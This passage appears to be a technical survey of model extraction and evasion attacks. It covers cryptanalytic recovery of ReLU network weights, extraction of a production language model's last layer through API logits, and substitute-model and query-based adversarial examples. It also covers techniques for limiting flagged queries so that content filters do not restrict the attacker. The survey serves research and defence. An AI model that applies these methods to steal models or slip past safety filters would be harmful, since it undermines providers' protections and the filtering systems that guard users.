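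Griffin and Corso (2026), in *The Label Imitation Game*, estimate that human labels for VOC, a standard object-detection dataset, would cost $1,442 at Amazon's rates. Machine labels for all the detection datasets in their study cost $1.18. Their main concern is label quality, because vision-language models sometimes report objects that are not there with high confidence. Discarding low-confidence labels therefore removes many correct ones and keeps some of the worst mistakes.

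Griffin and Corso trained a separate network to catch these errors by comparing each labelled object with other examples of its supposed class. This improved the labels' F1 score by 28% for the categories on which the vision-language models did worst. Detectors trained on the cleaned labels could also recognise up to 27 classes that they otherwise missed entirely. The checking network needed no new human labels for the detection task, but it had learned from existing human-labelled image datasets covering 1,303 classes.

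Some developers still have people do part of the labelling. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026), a public model draws the boxes and people answer questions about only some of the objects, which cost significantly less than fully manual labelling. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), people checked a language model's annotations of 64 stories. This took 24 hours in all, compared with an estimated 69 hours for annotating them by hand. Each model that ran online cost less than one yuan in fees.

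The price of labels is largely no longer a barrier for everyday images and ordinary text. A rival who wants a sentiment model or a detector of common objects can get labels from a general model without copying a competitor's model. The rival still needs unlabelled inputs, but so would an attacker who wanted a good copy.

Training a classifier on GPT-5.2's answers is an alternative to extraction that uses the same steps, querying a model behind a service and training on its outputs. The classifier learns one narrow skill from a general model, whereas an extraction attack aims to replace the product that the target's owner sells.

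### Labels still worth taking

Cheap labels from general-purpose models are least reliable where human labels cost the most. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models the written guidelines that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had followed, then compared the models' labels with the experts'. With plain instructions, four models agreed with the experts on 64% to 69% of items on average, but agreement was 43% to 47% on one legal dataset and 84% to 87% on another. Asking the models to reason step by step made their labels slightly worse on average, and two models built for longer reasoning were seldom significantly better.

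Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well do better, and each dataset had only 200 items. The wide range between datasets is probably the more lasting finding. A developer cannot tell from a model's general ability whether its labels will be good for a specialised task, and needs some expert labels to find out.

Accuracy figures also understate the harm some mistakes do. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some classifications of political ideology. Using 100 human labels prevented false discoveries better than using 100,000 machine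 labels. If a model makes more mistakes on one party's statements than on another's, adding more of its labels only repeats the bias.

A specialised target model may avoid such errors if its owner paid experts for its labels or corrected them over several years. Its answers could be worth collecting even if they cost more than a language model's. A model that reads gallbladder scans is one candidate, if the attacker can find enough varied scans to send.

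Labels can also record events that an outsider never observes. A bank learns that a transaction was fraudulent when a customer complains, and a factory learns that a part was faulty when it breaks. Neither a crowdworker nor a language model can supply these labels from the input alone. The target's answers are an imperfect substitute because they are only predictions of the events, but they may be the only evidence a rival can get. Conventions that exist only inside one company are just as hard to label from outside. If a manufacturer has its own definition of an acceptable scratch, a rival can infer that definition from the answers of the manufacturer's model.

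An attacker who wants fidelity must get labels from the target, because no other source reveals the target's particular mistakes. Lower labelling prices therefore weaken the motive for stealing a model to use it, but not the motive for stealing one to study it.

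## Recovering the model's exact parameters

An attacker who wants to study a model would ideally have its actual parameters. Training a copy does not reveal them, and the randomness of training limits how closely the copy agrees with the target. The attacker can instead calculate the parameters from the model's individual answers, as Tramèr and colleagues did for logistic regression. This also works for some networks of ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero.

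The attack needs no examples or labels from the model's task. A ReLU network's output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes abruptly. The parameters alone determine where these abrupt changes occur, so an attacker can find them with random inputs.

### What one neuron reveals

Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

$$f(x) = 2\cdot\max(0,\; 3x - 6)$$

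Suppose a network has a single ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 3, a bias of −6 and an outgoing weight of 2. The attacker knows the network's form but not these three numbers. Querying 0, 1, 3 and 4 gives 0, 0, 6 and 12. The first two points lie on the line $y=0$ and the other two on the line $y=6x-12$. The lines meet at $x=2$, where the slope changes. This point is called a kink, or a critical point.

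At the kink, the neuron's input $wx+b$ is exactly zero, so $2w+b=0$ and the ratio of bias to weight is −2. To the right of the kink, the slope is the incoming weight times the outgoing weight $a$, so $aw=6$. The attacker now has two equations for three unknowns, and no further query will provide a third. For any positive number $c$, the parameters

$$w = 3c, \qquad b = -6c, \qquad a = \frac{2}{c}$$

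produce the same function. With $c=\tfrac13$, for example, the network is $6\cdot\max(0,\,x-2)$, which gives the same answer as the original for every input. The attacker can pick any value of $c$ and lose nothing.

The order of neurons within a layer is also impossible to recover. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists two more changes that no query can detect: merging two neurons with identical weights and biases, and deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. It also cites Charles Fefferman's 1994 proof that, for networks with smooth sigmoid activations, complete knowledge of the outputs determines the architecture and weights up to trivial changes of this kind.

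### From one neuron to several layers

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared the task to breaking a cipher. The attacker feeds chosen inputs into a network to find its weights, much as a cryptanalyst feeds chosen messages into an encryption device to find its secret key. Being able to choose the inputs matters a great deal. Blum and Rivest proved that, given only a fixed list of inputs and answers, even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits them is NP-complete.

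The attack first uses bisection to find the kinks along a random line through the input space. At each kink, the attacker measures how much the slope changes in each input direction. Suppose the neuron in the example had a second input and computed $2\cdot\max(0,\,3x_1-x_2-6)$. Crossing the kink would change the slope by 6 in the $x_1$ direction and by −2 in the $x_2$ direction, so the attacker could infer that the two weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. Every other neuron contributes the same amount to the slope on both sides of the kink, so its effect cancels when the attacker takes the difference.

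In a deep network, the attacker does not know which layer a kink comes from. Kinks caused by the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, whereas kinks from deeper neurons give ratios that vary from place to place, so the attacker keeps the ratios that recur. After recovering the whole first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer.

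Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can no longer set their inputs freely. On average, about half of the previous layer's neurons output zero at any kink, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial results from several kinks of the same neuron. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so Carlini and colleagues added a step that doubles the number of correct binary digits.

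The table gives some of their results. The target returned one unrounded number per query. The last column shows the largest difference between the target's and the copy's outputs for inputs between 0 and 1.

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 371,000 | $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |
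| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 228,000 | $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | $4 \times 10^{-12}$ |

The largest of these networks recognised handwritten digits, and the attack on it took less than an hour. An earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues had used 1.2 million queries on a network of this size, but some of the weights it recovered were off by almost 0.3. In the new attack, the largest error in any weight was about $10^{-9}$.

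### The missing signs

The number $c$ in the example has to be positive. The function $2\cdot\max(0,\,6-3x)$ also has a kink at $x=2$, where its slope rises by 6, from −6 to 0. With a single neuron, the attacker can tell the two functions apart by which side is flat. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes of their own on both sides, so the attacker can recover the neuron's weights from the kink only up to a common factor, which may be negative. If the attacker gets the sign wrong, the copied neuron is active exactly when the original is inactive.

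If the layers are narrow enough, the attacker can determine a neuron's sign by finding an input change that affects only that neuron in its layer and checking whether the output changes. Otherwise, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in the layer. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, which limited the attack to a few tens of neurons per layer beyond the first.

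Canales-Martínez and colleagues showed how to determine the signs one neuron at a time. Starting from a kink, they change the input slightly in the direction that affects the chosen neuron most, and then in the opposite direction. The neuron passes the change on its active side and blocks it on its inactive side, so the output usually changes more when the input moves to the active side. Other neurons add noise, so the method repeats the comparison at 200 kinks. The computing time is then polynomial in the number of neurons.

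The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters. Trying every combination of neuron signs would have meant $2^{256}$ possibilities per layer. The new method would take about 32 minutes for the whole network on a 256-core computer. Across all eight layers, it initially got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, all among the uncertain cases set aside for a second check.

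This experiment recovered only the signs, not the whole network. The classifier was right on just 52.5% of test images, which is typical of networks this simple but far below the best CIFAR-10 models. According to Ito and colleagues, complete extraction of trained networks from scores came only in 2026, with *Navigating the Deep*.

### Finding kinks from labels

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes directly, but the boundary between two classes is also made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever a second feature $y$ is greater than $f(x)$ from the example. Its boundary is level until $x=2$ and then rises with a slope of 6. By bisecting on $y$ at $x=0$, 1, 3 and 4, the attacker gets the same four numbers as before, but each takes a series of queries instead of one.

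An attacker who sees only labels can use a kink in the model's function only where it meets the boundary between classes. As with linear classifiers, the attacker also cannot determine the overall scale of the model's outputs.

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024, but it worked only on limited kinds of network and took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), presented at Eurocrypt 2025, removed the exponential step. To find a neuron's sign, this attack follows the class boundary away from a bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance tends to be shorter on the neuron's active side, where its output affects later layers.

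Ito and colleagues point out that the experiments on trained networks read this information from inside the model, which a real attacker could not do. The attack's developers later ran it using only queries, but on an artificial network with three layers of 32 neurons. The network had orthogonal weights, and biases set so that each neuron was active about half the time, which made the signs much easier to find.

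### Neurons that almost never switch

The polynomial-time claim assumes that the attacker can find kinks for every neuron. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\,x+1000)$ has its kink at $x=-1000$, so an attacker who tries inputs between −10 and 10 sees only the straight line $x+1000$. With one layer, the attacker could find the kink by trying more negative inputs. Deep inside a network, however, the earlier layers restrict which values can reach the neuron, and it may be active for practically every input.

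*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* measured how often neurons switch between active and inactive in trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer. The chance of seeing a layer's least-active switcher change state fell exponentially with depth, so the number of queries needed to see it switch grows exponentially. Missing a neuron that is always inactive does no harm, because it contributes nothing to the output. But when the attack missed one always-active neuron in the ninth layer, its estimates of the tenth layer's weights contained an error that more kinks did not remove.

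Canales-Martínez and colleagues had considered neurons that are always active. They expected the next layer to absorb them, because such a neuron only multiplies and adds, and they found none in their trained eight-layer network. The 2025 study shows that an attack does not absorb these neurons automatically. It proposes cross-layer extraction, which uses kinks in the next layer to recover the combined effect of the two layers. In a test on a layer with 13 always-active neurons, this worked almost perfectly, although the attacker could not separate the neurons' individual weights.

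A copy made this way gives the right answer unless one of the neurons switches. The objection therefore seems to defeat the claim that deep networks can be recovered exactly in polynomial time, but leave open the possibility of a copy that differs from the target only on extremely rare inputs. The researchers also describe both their attack and the earlier one as entirely theoretical, because they assume that the attacker can locate kinks without numerical error.

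### A complete attack from labels

In September 2026, Ito and colleagues reported what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. The targets had 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

Their main improvement was in finding the signs. At each bend, the attacker has already measured the direction of the class boundary on both sides. Only the direction on the neuron's active side includes a contribution from that neuron, so over many bends, the similarity between the boundary's direction and the neuron's weights varies more on that side. The attacker can calculate this variation without further queries. In a separate test with wider layers and error-free measurements, this method found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per neuron, compared with 337 for the earlier method.

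| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active for at most 1% of random inputs. Collecting bends took nearly all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. For each bend, the attacker must measure the boundary's direction on both sides, which requires a separate search for each of the 784 input values.

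The agreement figures in the table come from 100,000 inputs of random noise, not from images. A neuron that almost never activates on noise might activate on an image of a digit or shoe, so agreement on ordinary inputs could be lower.

At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per query, the 2020 attack on the digit classifier would cost about $300, while the label-only attacks would cost $530,000 for a four-layer network and over $10 million for a six-layer one. Hand-labelling all 60,000 training images in either the digit or the clothing dataset would cost about $2,400 at 4 cents per image, so recovering a small network from labels would not save money on annotation.

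### How far this is from deployed networks

The networks in the label-only experiment have about 14,000 parameters. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, has 6.7 million, and large language models have billions. Size is an obstacle, and the attacks also depend on assumptions that many services do not meet.

- **Precision.** The target must calculate with high precision, typically using 64-bit numbers, and the score-based attacks also need precise answers. Rounded scores would hide small changes in slope. The attacker could take larger steps to make the changes visible, but in a network with many neurons a larger step is likely to cross another kink.
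- **Inputs.** The attacker must be able to send any list of real numbers. An image service that accepts only whole pixel values from 0 to 255 does not allow the tiny steps used to locate a kink.
- **Architecture.** The attacker must know the number of layers and neurons. The published attacks assume fully connected layers, although a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, can be written as a special case.
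- **Activation.** The function must have sharp bends, as ReLU and its close relatives do. Smooth functions have no kinks to find.

Carlini and colleagues considered only the last of these fundamental to their method. Two papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, address targets whose architecture the attacker does not know. Other recent work deals with different activation functions and rounding errors. In 2023, Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, as an open problem. They added that text is difficult because it consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount.

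### The last layer of a language model

One part of a language model can be recovered without finding any kinks. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, $h$, and the last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to give one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

The model's hidden width, $d$, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Each full set of logits is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns of $W$, so the logits cannot vary freely.

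Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of 2, and three prompts produce the hidden lists $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. The attacker sees only the matrix on the right, with one column per prompt:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 2\\ 2 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 2\\ 2 & 1 & -1\\ 3 & 4 & 1\\ 0 & 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

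The third column is the second minus the first, and any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two. The answers therefore span two dimensions, which reveals that the hidden width is 2.

The first two columns also serve as a copy of the last layer. They equal $WA$, where $A$ is the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$ of hidden lists that the attacker never sees. The attacker cannot separate $W$ from $A$, because a model with last layer $WA$ and hidden lists $A^{-1}h$ would produce the same logits. This is a broader version of the freedom to rescale a ReLU neuron, since it mixes all the hidden values instead of scaling each one separately.

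Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Because real models round their numbers, extra columns are never exact combinations of earlier ones, so the researchers counted the independent directions that stood clearly above the noise. The services returned scores for only a few tokens at a time, but they also let customers adjust the logits of chosen tokens, and the researchers used this to reconstruct complete sets of logits.

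"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the last layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, up to the unknown matrix $A$, for less than $20, and finding hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The paper also reports determining the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though it does not publish the number, and estimates that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, Ada's last layer contains about 51 million numbers, far more than any of the ReLU attacks recovered. The attack cost so little because this layer is linear, like the equations for logistic regression.

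The attack stops at the last layer. The attacker knows the hidden lists only up to the matrix $A$ and cannot choose them freely, so there is no obvious way to remove this layer and continue with the one below. The hidden width gives a rough idea of a model's total size, because developers tend to build models with similar proportions.

OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers told them about the attack. One proposed remedy was to stop customers from adjusting logits and receiving scores in the same query. This makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it, since the researchers also described slower versions that need no scores.

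Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently developed a similar method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden width at about 4,096. They also showed that the space of possible outputs can identify a model, so a customer could detect an unannounced update.

Their later paper, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), uses the fact that language models normalise the hidden list before the last layer, which confines the outputs to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse within that space. The ellipse contains more information about the parameters than the space alone, but the researchers could extract it only from small models and consider extraction infeasible for models of commercial size.

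## Fooling the model without labelled data

An attacker can make adversarial examples by knowing which small changes push an input across the boundary between two classes, without having the target's exact parameters or a very good copy of it. The attacker can find these changes on a substitute model and then send the altered inputs to the target, or query the target with successive altered versions of a single input until the predicted class changes.

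The cost of labels was an obstacle only to attacks that train a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) note that earlier attacks on deep networks relied either on the target's parameters or on a separately collected training set for a substitute. They considered the second approach infeasible without a large labelled dataset. An attack that searches by repeatedly querying the service needs no dataset, because the attacker can tell from the answers whether the latest change to the input has worked.

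### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Papernot and colleagues replaced the labelled training set with inputs that the attacker makes and the target labels. For a digit classifier, the attacker might start with ten images of each digit, query the target for their labels and train a first substitute. The attacker then makes a new input from each old one:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial G_{f(x)}}{\partial x}\right)$$

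Here $f(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, $G_{f(x)}$ is the substitute's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the score. This moves each input in a direction where the substitute's answer changes quickly, and the target's labels for the new inputs show whether its answer changes there too. The attacker adds the new inputs and their labels to the training set, retrains the substitute and repeats the procedure.

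The training set doubles in each round, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To limit this growth, Papernot and colleagues tested a version that extends only a random selection of the images after the first few rounds. Ten rounds then take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also tried choosing the new inputs with random noise, but substitutes trained this way failed to learn.

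Once the substitute is ready, the attacker can compute an adversarial example from its parameters. The simplest way is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the substitute's error $L$ on the correct label:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

The attacker then relies on transfer, where an example made for one model often fools another. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to similar class boundaries, and found that the substitute's gradients correlated with the target's. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow report in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that transfer also occurs between models trained by quite different techniques.

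### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted neural networks for its customers. MetaMind trained a classifier with about 95% accuracy, but the researchers could not see its design or parameters. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad as starting images for one substitute. After six rounds, this substitute recognised only 67% of test digits, but 78.7% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the target. Another substitute, which started from 150 images in the public test set, reached 81.2% accuracy, and 84.2% of its adversarial examples fooled the target.

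They then attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The table shows how often each target misclassified the altered digits when the substitute was a neural network and when it was a logistic regression model.

| Queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
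| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

These rates include digits that the targets would have got wrong anyway, about 8% of the total. Human labels for 800 images would have cost about $32 at 4 cents each, so using the target's labels saved the attacker little money.

The results show less about commercial services than readers might assume from the companies' names. The researchers had trained all three targets through their own accounts on a public dataset, and Amazon's was a logistic regression model. As Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), the Google service was one that customers trained with their own data, not Cloud Vision, which Google had already trained on large amounts of its own data. The changes to the images were also large. With $\epsilon$ at 0.3, each pixel moved by up to 30% of the range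 from black to white, although Papernot and colleagues judged that people could still read the digits. Suya and colleagues write that this kind of substitute training fails for complex image classification.

A substitute's accuracy was a poor guide to how often its adversarial examples fooled the target. In a test on 43 types of traffic sign, Papernot and colleagues trained one substitute from 500 starting images and two from 1,000. The first classified 60% of signs correctly, compared with 71% for the other two, but its adversarial examples fooled the target about as often or more often. An attacker apparently does not need a very accurate model, as long as the substitute's decision boundaries run in roughly the same directions as the target's.

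The substitute's architecture mattered more than Papernot and colleagues suggest in their summary, where they describe its effect as limited. In one of their tests, eight architectures that differed from the target's gave success rates between 43% and 66%, while a substitute with the target's own architecture reached 76%.

A substitute can also defeat some defences that stop an attacker who has the target's parameters. These defences flatten the target's response around ordinary inputs, which leaves no useful gradient to follow. The substitute's response is not flattened in this way, so its gradients still point towards the boundary. Training the target on adversarial examples helped much more when those examples contained large changes. When Papernot and colleagues trained a target on changes of 0.15, changes of 0.3 made with a substitute still fooled it 38.5% of the time, and changes of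 0.4 fooled it 71% of the time. Training on changes of 0.3 cut these rates to 1.3% and 10.3%.

### Public models in place of trained substitutes

An attacker can now often download a substitute model instead of training one with queries. Suya and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs by preparing adversarial examples on four public classifiers at once and trying them on classifiers with other architectures. When they allowed changes of up to 16/255 of the brightness range and counted any wrong label as a success, nearly all the methods they compared succeeded close to 100% of the time against ordinary targets. With a limit of 8/255, success could fall below 60%.

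Forcing a particular wrong label was harder and took more computation. Researchers often stop these attacks after a fixed number of steps, but one method succeeded less than 20% of the time at the usual stopping point and nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. An attacker who cannot query the target has no reliable way to decide how long to run the attack. The examples fooled the four local models almost at once, long before their success against the target peaked. Against a target trained to resist adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept improving by every local measure.

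The substitutes and targets in these tests were all trained on ImageNet, which makes attacks more likely to transfer. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that attacks succeed significantly less often when the models' training data overlap less. A company's private model, trained on its own images and classes, should therefore be harder to fool in this way.

A few attacks use neither queries nor pretrained models. Suya and colleagues list one that manipulates the frequencies that make up a picture, and two that train a shallow network on a small number of images similar to the target's training data. So few images can't train a good classifier, but the traffic-sign results suggest that a poor one may be enough. The attacker could label the images by eye, so the difficulty is finding ones similar enough to the target's, rather than labelling them.

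### Searching with scores

An attacker without a substitute can measure the target's gradient from its scores. Let $L(x)$ now be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so that the model makes a mistake once $L$ is positive. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount $h$, queries the target, lowers the value by the same amount and queries again:

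$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is an input with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one full estimate takes 6,144 queries. A typical ImageNet picture, with 150,528 values, would take 301,056. The gradient also changes as the image changes, so an attack that moves in several steps needs a new estimate for each.

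The first score-based attacks on neural networks estimated the gradient one value at a time. Later ones used fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions, as the data-free extraction attacks do.

Random search does not use the gradient. The best-known method, Square Attack, changes a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. Suppose a picture consisted of 100 squares, each with two possible settings, and the squares affected $L$ independently. Trying the other setting of each square once would find the best combination in 101 queries, including one for the original picture. In real networks, the effect of one square depends on the others, and the attacker gives up any finer pattern within a square, but the search still takes far fewer than 301,056 queries.

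Suya and colleagues report a test in which Square Attack fooled the target on every image, with an average of 2,317 queries. The number of queries needed varies widely between images. In another of their tests, the random noise the attack adds before receiving any answer was enough to fool the target on about 35% of the images.

An attacker can use public models to reduce the number of queries a search needs. Suya and colleagues first tried examples prepared on four local models, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which those examples failed. This cut the average from 2,317 queries to 117, and the attack still succeeded on every image. A published method that used the same four models in a more elaborate way needed an average of 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images.

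### Searching along the boundary with labels

When the service returns only labels, a small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker has to work at the decision boundary, where a small change can alter it. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes a procedure that most of these attacks share. The attacker picks a direction, for example towards a picture of another class, and uses bisection to find how far the input must move in that direction before the label changes. The attacker then looks for directions in which this distance is shorter.

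The two-feature classifier from earlier, with its boundary at $x_1 - x_2 + 1 = 0$, shows how one label can guide the search. From the point $(0,0)$, the boundary is at distance 1 in the direction $(0,1)$. To test the direction $(-1,3)$, the attacker queries the point at distance 1 along it, which is about $(-0.32, 0.95)$. The label there is negative, so the boundary is closer in this direction, and bisection gives a distance of 0.79. Testing more directions in the same way leads towards the nearest boundary point, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, at distance 0.71.

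Attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next direction. OPT tries many random adjustments to $\theta$, measures the distance for each by bisection, and combines the results to estimate the gradient of the distance. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT use only one query per adjustment, to learn whether it makes the distance longer or shorter. This gives a rougher estimate with far fewer queries. RayS moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, reverses the direction inside a rectangle, and keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient.

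Debenedetti and colleagues ran these attacks on an ImageNet classifier and counted the queries needed to bring the change to an image within a limit. One limit is a total Euclidean distance of 10, which is about 6.6/255 per value if the change is spread evenly. The other is a change of at most 8/255 to each value. The last column gives the share of queries for which the classifier still returned the class the attacker wanted to avoid.

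| Limit on the change | Attack | Median queries | Still in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance 10 | OPT | 9,731 | 51% |
| Total distance 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 84% |
| Total distance 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 53% |
| Total distance 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 54% |
| 8/255 per value | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 50% |
| 8/255 per value | RayS | 328 | 74% |

Boundary Attack, the oldest of these methods, originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Research has since greatly reduced the number of queries label-only attacks need, but they remain weak when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Suya and colleagues put the best label-only attack's success rate at 20% with 10,000 queries, while attacks that see all scores succeed almost every time.

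Search and substitute training also differ in how their query counts grow with the number of pictures. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train a substitute and then made 10,000 adversarial digits with it. A search needs new queries for each picture, so at 328 queries each, 10,000 pictures would take about 3.3 million. The comparison is rough because photographs are harder than digits, but an attacker with many inputs to disguise has a reason to want a substitute even when labels are free.

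### When an extra score made the attack worse

Many services return only the top few scores. This hardly limits an attacker who will accept any wrong label, because the correct class stays on top, with its score visible, until the attack succeeds. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, that class may be missing from the output, and the attacker then can't measure whether a change to the input raises its score.

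Ilyas and colleagues got round this by starting from a picture of the wanted class, which the model ranks first, and gradually making the picture more like the original while keeping the wanted class among the top results. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to work the same way. The earlier attack's rule for when to move closer to the original did not work when copied directly, so they devised one that relaxes after repeated failures. They then compared both methods with SignFlip, a label-only attack, on a service that returns one label with its score, allowing each attack up to 100,000 queries.

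The adapted Square Attack did much better than the method of Ilyas and colleagues, but at most query counts it lost to SignFlip, which ignored the score. Having the score can't hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it and run SignFlip, but the result shows that researchers have not yet found a good way to use a single score in targeted attacks. Suya and colleagues suggest building on label-only methods instead of adapting methods designed for full scores. A provider who saw only the older attack's results might conclude that returning one score is fairly safe, even though a stronger attack was available.

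### Queries that a service flags

All these comparisons count every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues object that this is wrong for the systems that attackers most want to fool, such as filters for malware or prohibited images. An ordinary holiday photograph costs the sender almost nothing, but an upload that the filter flags may lead the provider to restrict or close the account. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

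$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$, the extra cost of a flagged one, is much larger. In the table of label-only attacks, at least half of each attack's queries would count as flagged. RayS, with a median of 328 queries, would trigger the filter 244 times for a single picture. Against a provider who reacts to the tenth violation, that attack fails.

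Bisection causes part of the problem, because about half of its queries land on the flagged side of the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. In the same way, an attacker can approach the boundary from the permitted side in small steps and stop at the first flagged query. To locate the boundary to one part in 1,000, bisection takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Small steps take up to 1,000 queries, with one flagged. Taking large steps first and then small ones takes at most about 63 queries, with two flagged.

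This more than halved the number of flagged queries RayS needed, to between 103 and 181 depending on the task, but required two to three times as many unflagged ones. The tradeoff was much worse for attacks that limit total distance. The modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one.

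In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) argue that this approach goes too far in treating unflagged queries as free. Their method takes the ratio between the two costs as given. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point a tenth of the way into the remaining interval instead of halfway. To estimate gradients, the method samples around a point slightly to the permitted side of the boundary and gives more weight to the rarer flagged answers.

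Better algorithms have reduced the burden of flagged queries but have not removed it. On one ImageNet classifier, the improvement to HopSkipJump was small when a flagged query counted as two ordinary ones, with the median distance falling from 2.24 to 2.13 for the same total budget. When a flagged query counted as 1,000 ordinary ones, the median distance fell from 23.72 to 12.28. That is still above the distance of 10 that Debenedetti and colleagues used as their goal, even with a budget equal to 250,000 ordinary queries.

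Substitute models are more attractive when flagged queries are worse for the attacker than unflagged ones. An attacker who prepares examples on a public model triggers no filter until the first attempt on the target. Training a substitute on the target's answers gets some queries flagged, since the attacker has to see both sides of the boundary, but the training is done once, not for every picture.

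### What an evader has to change

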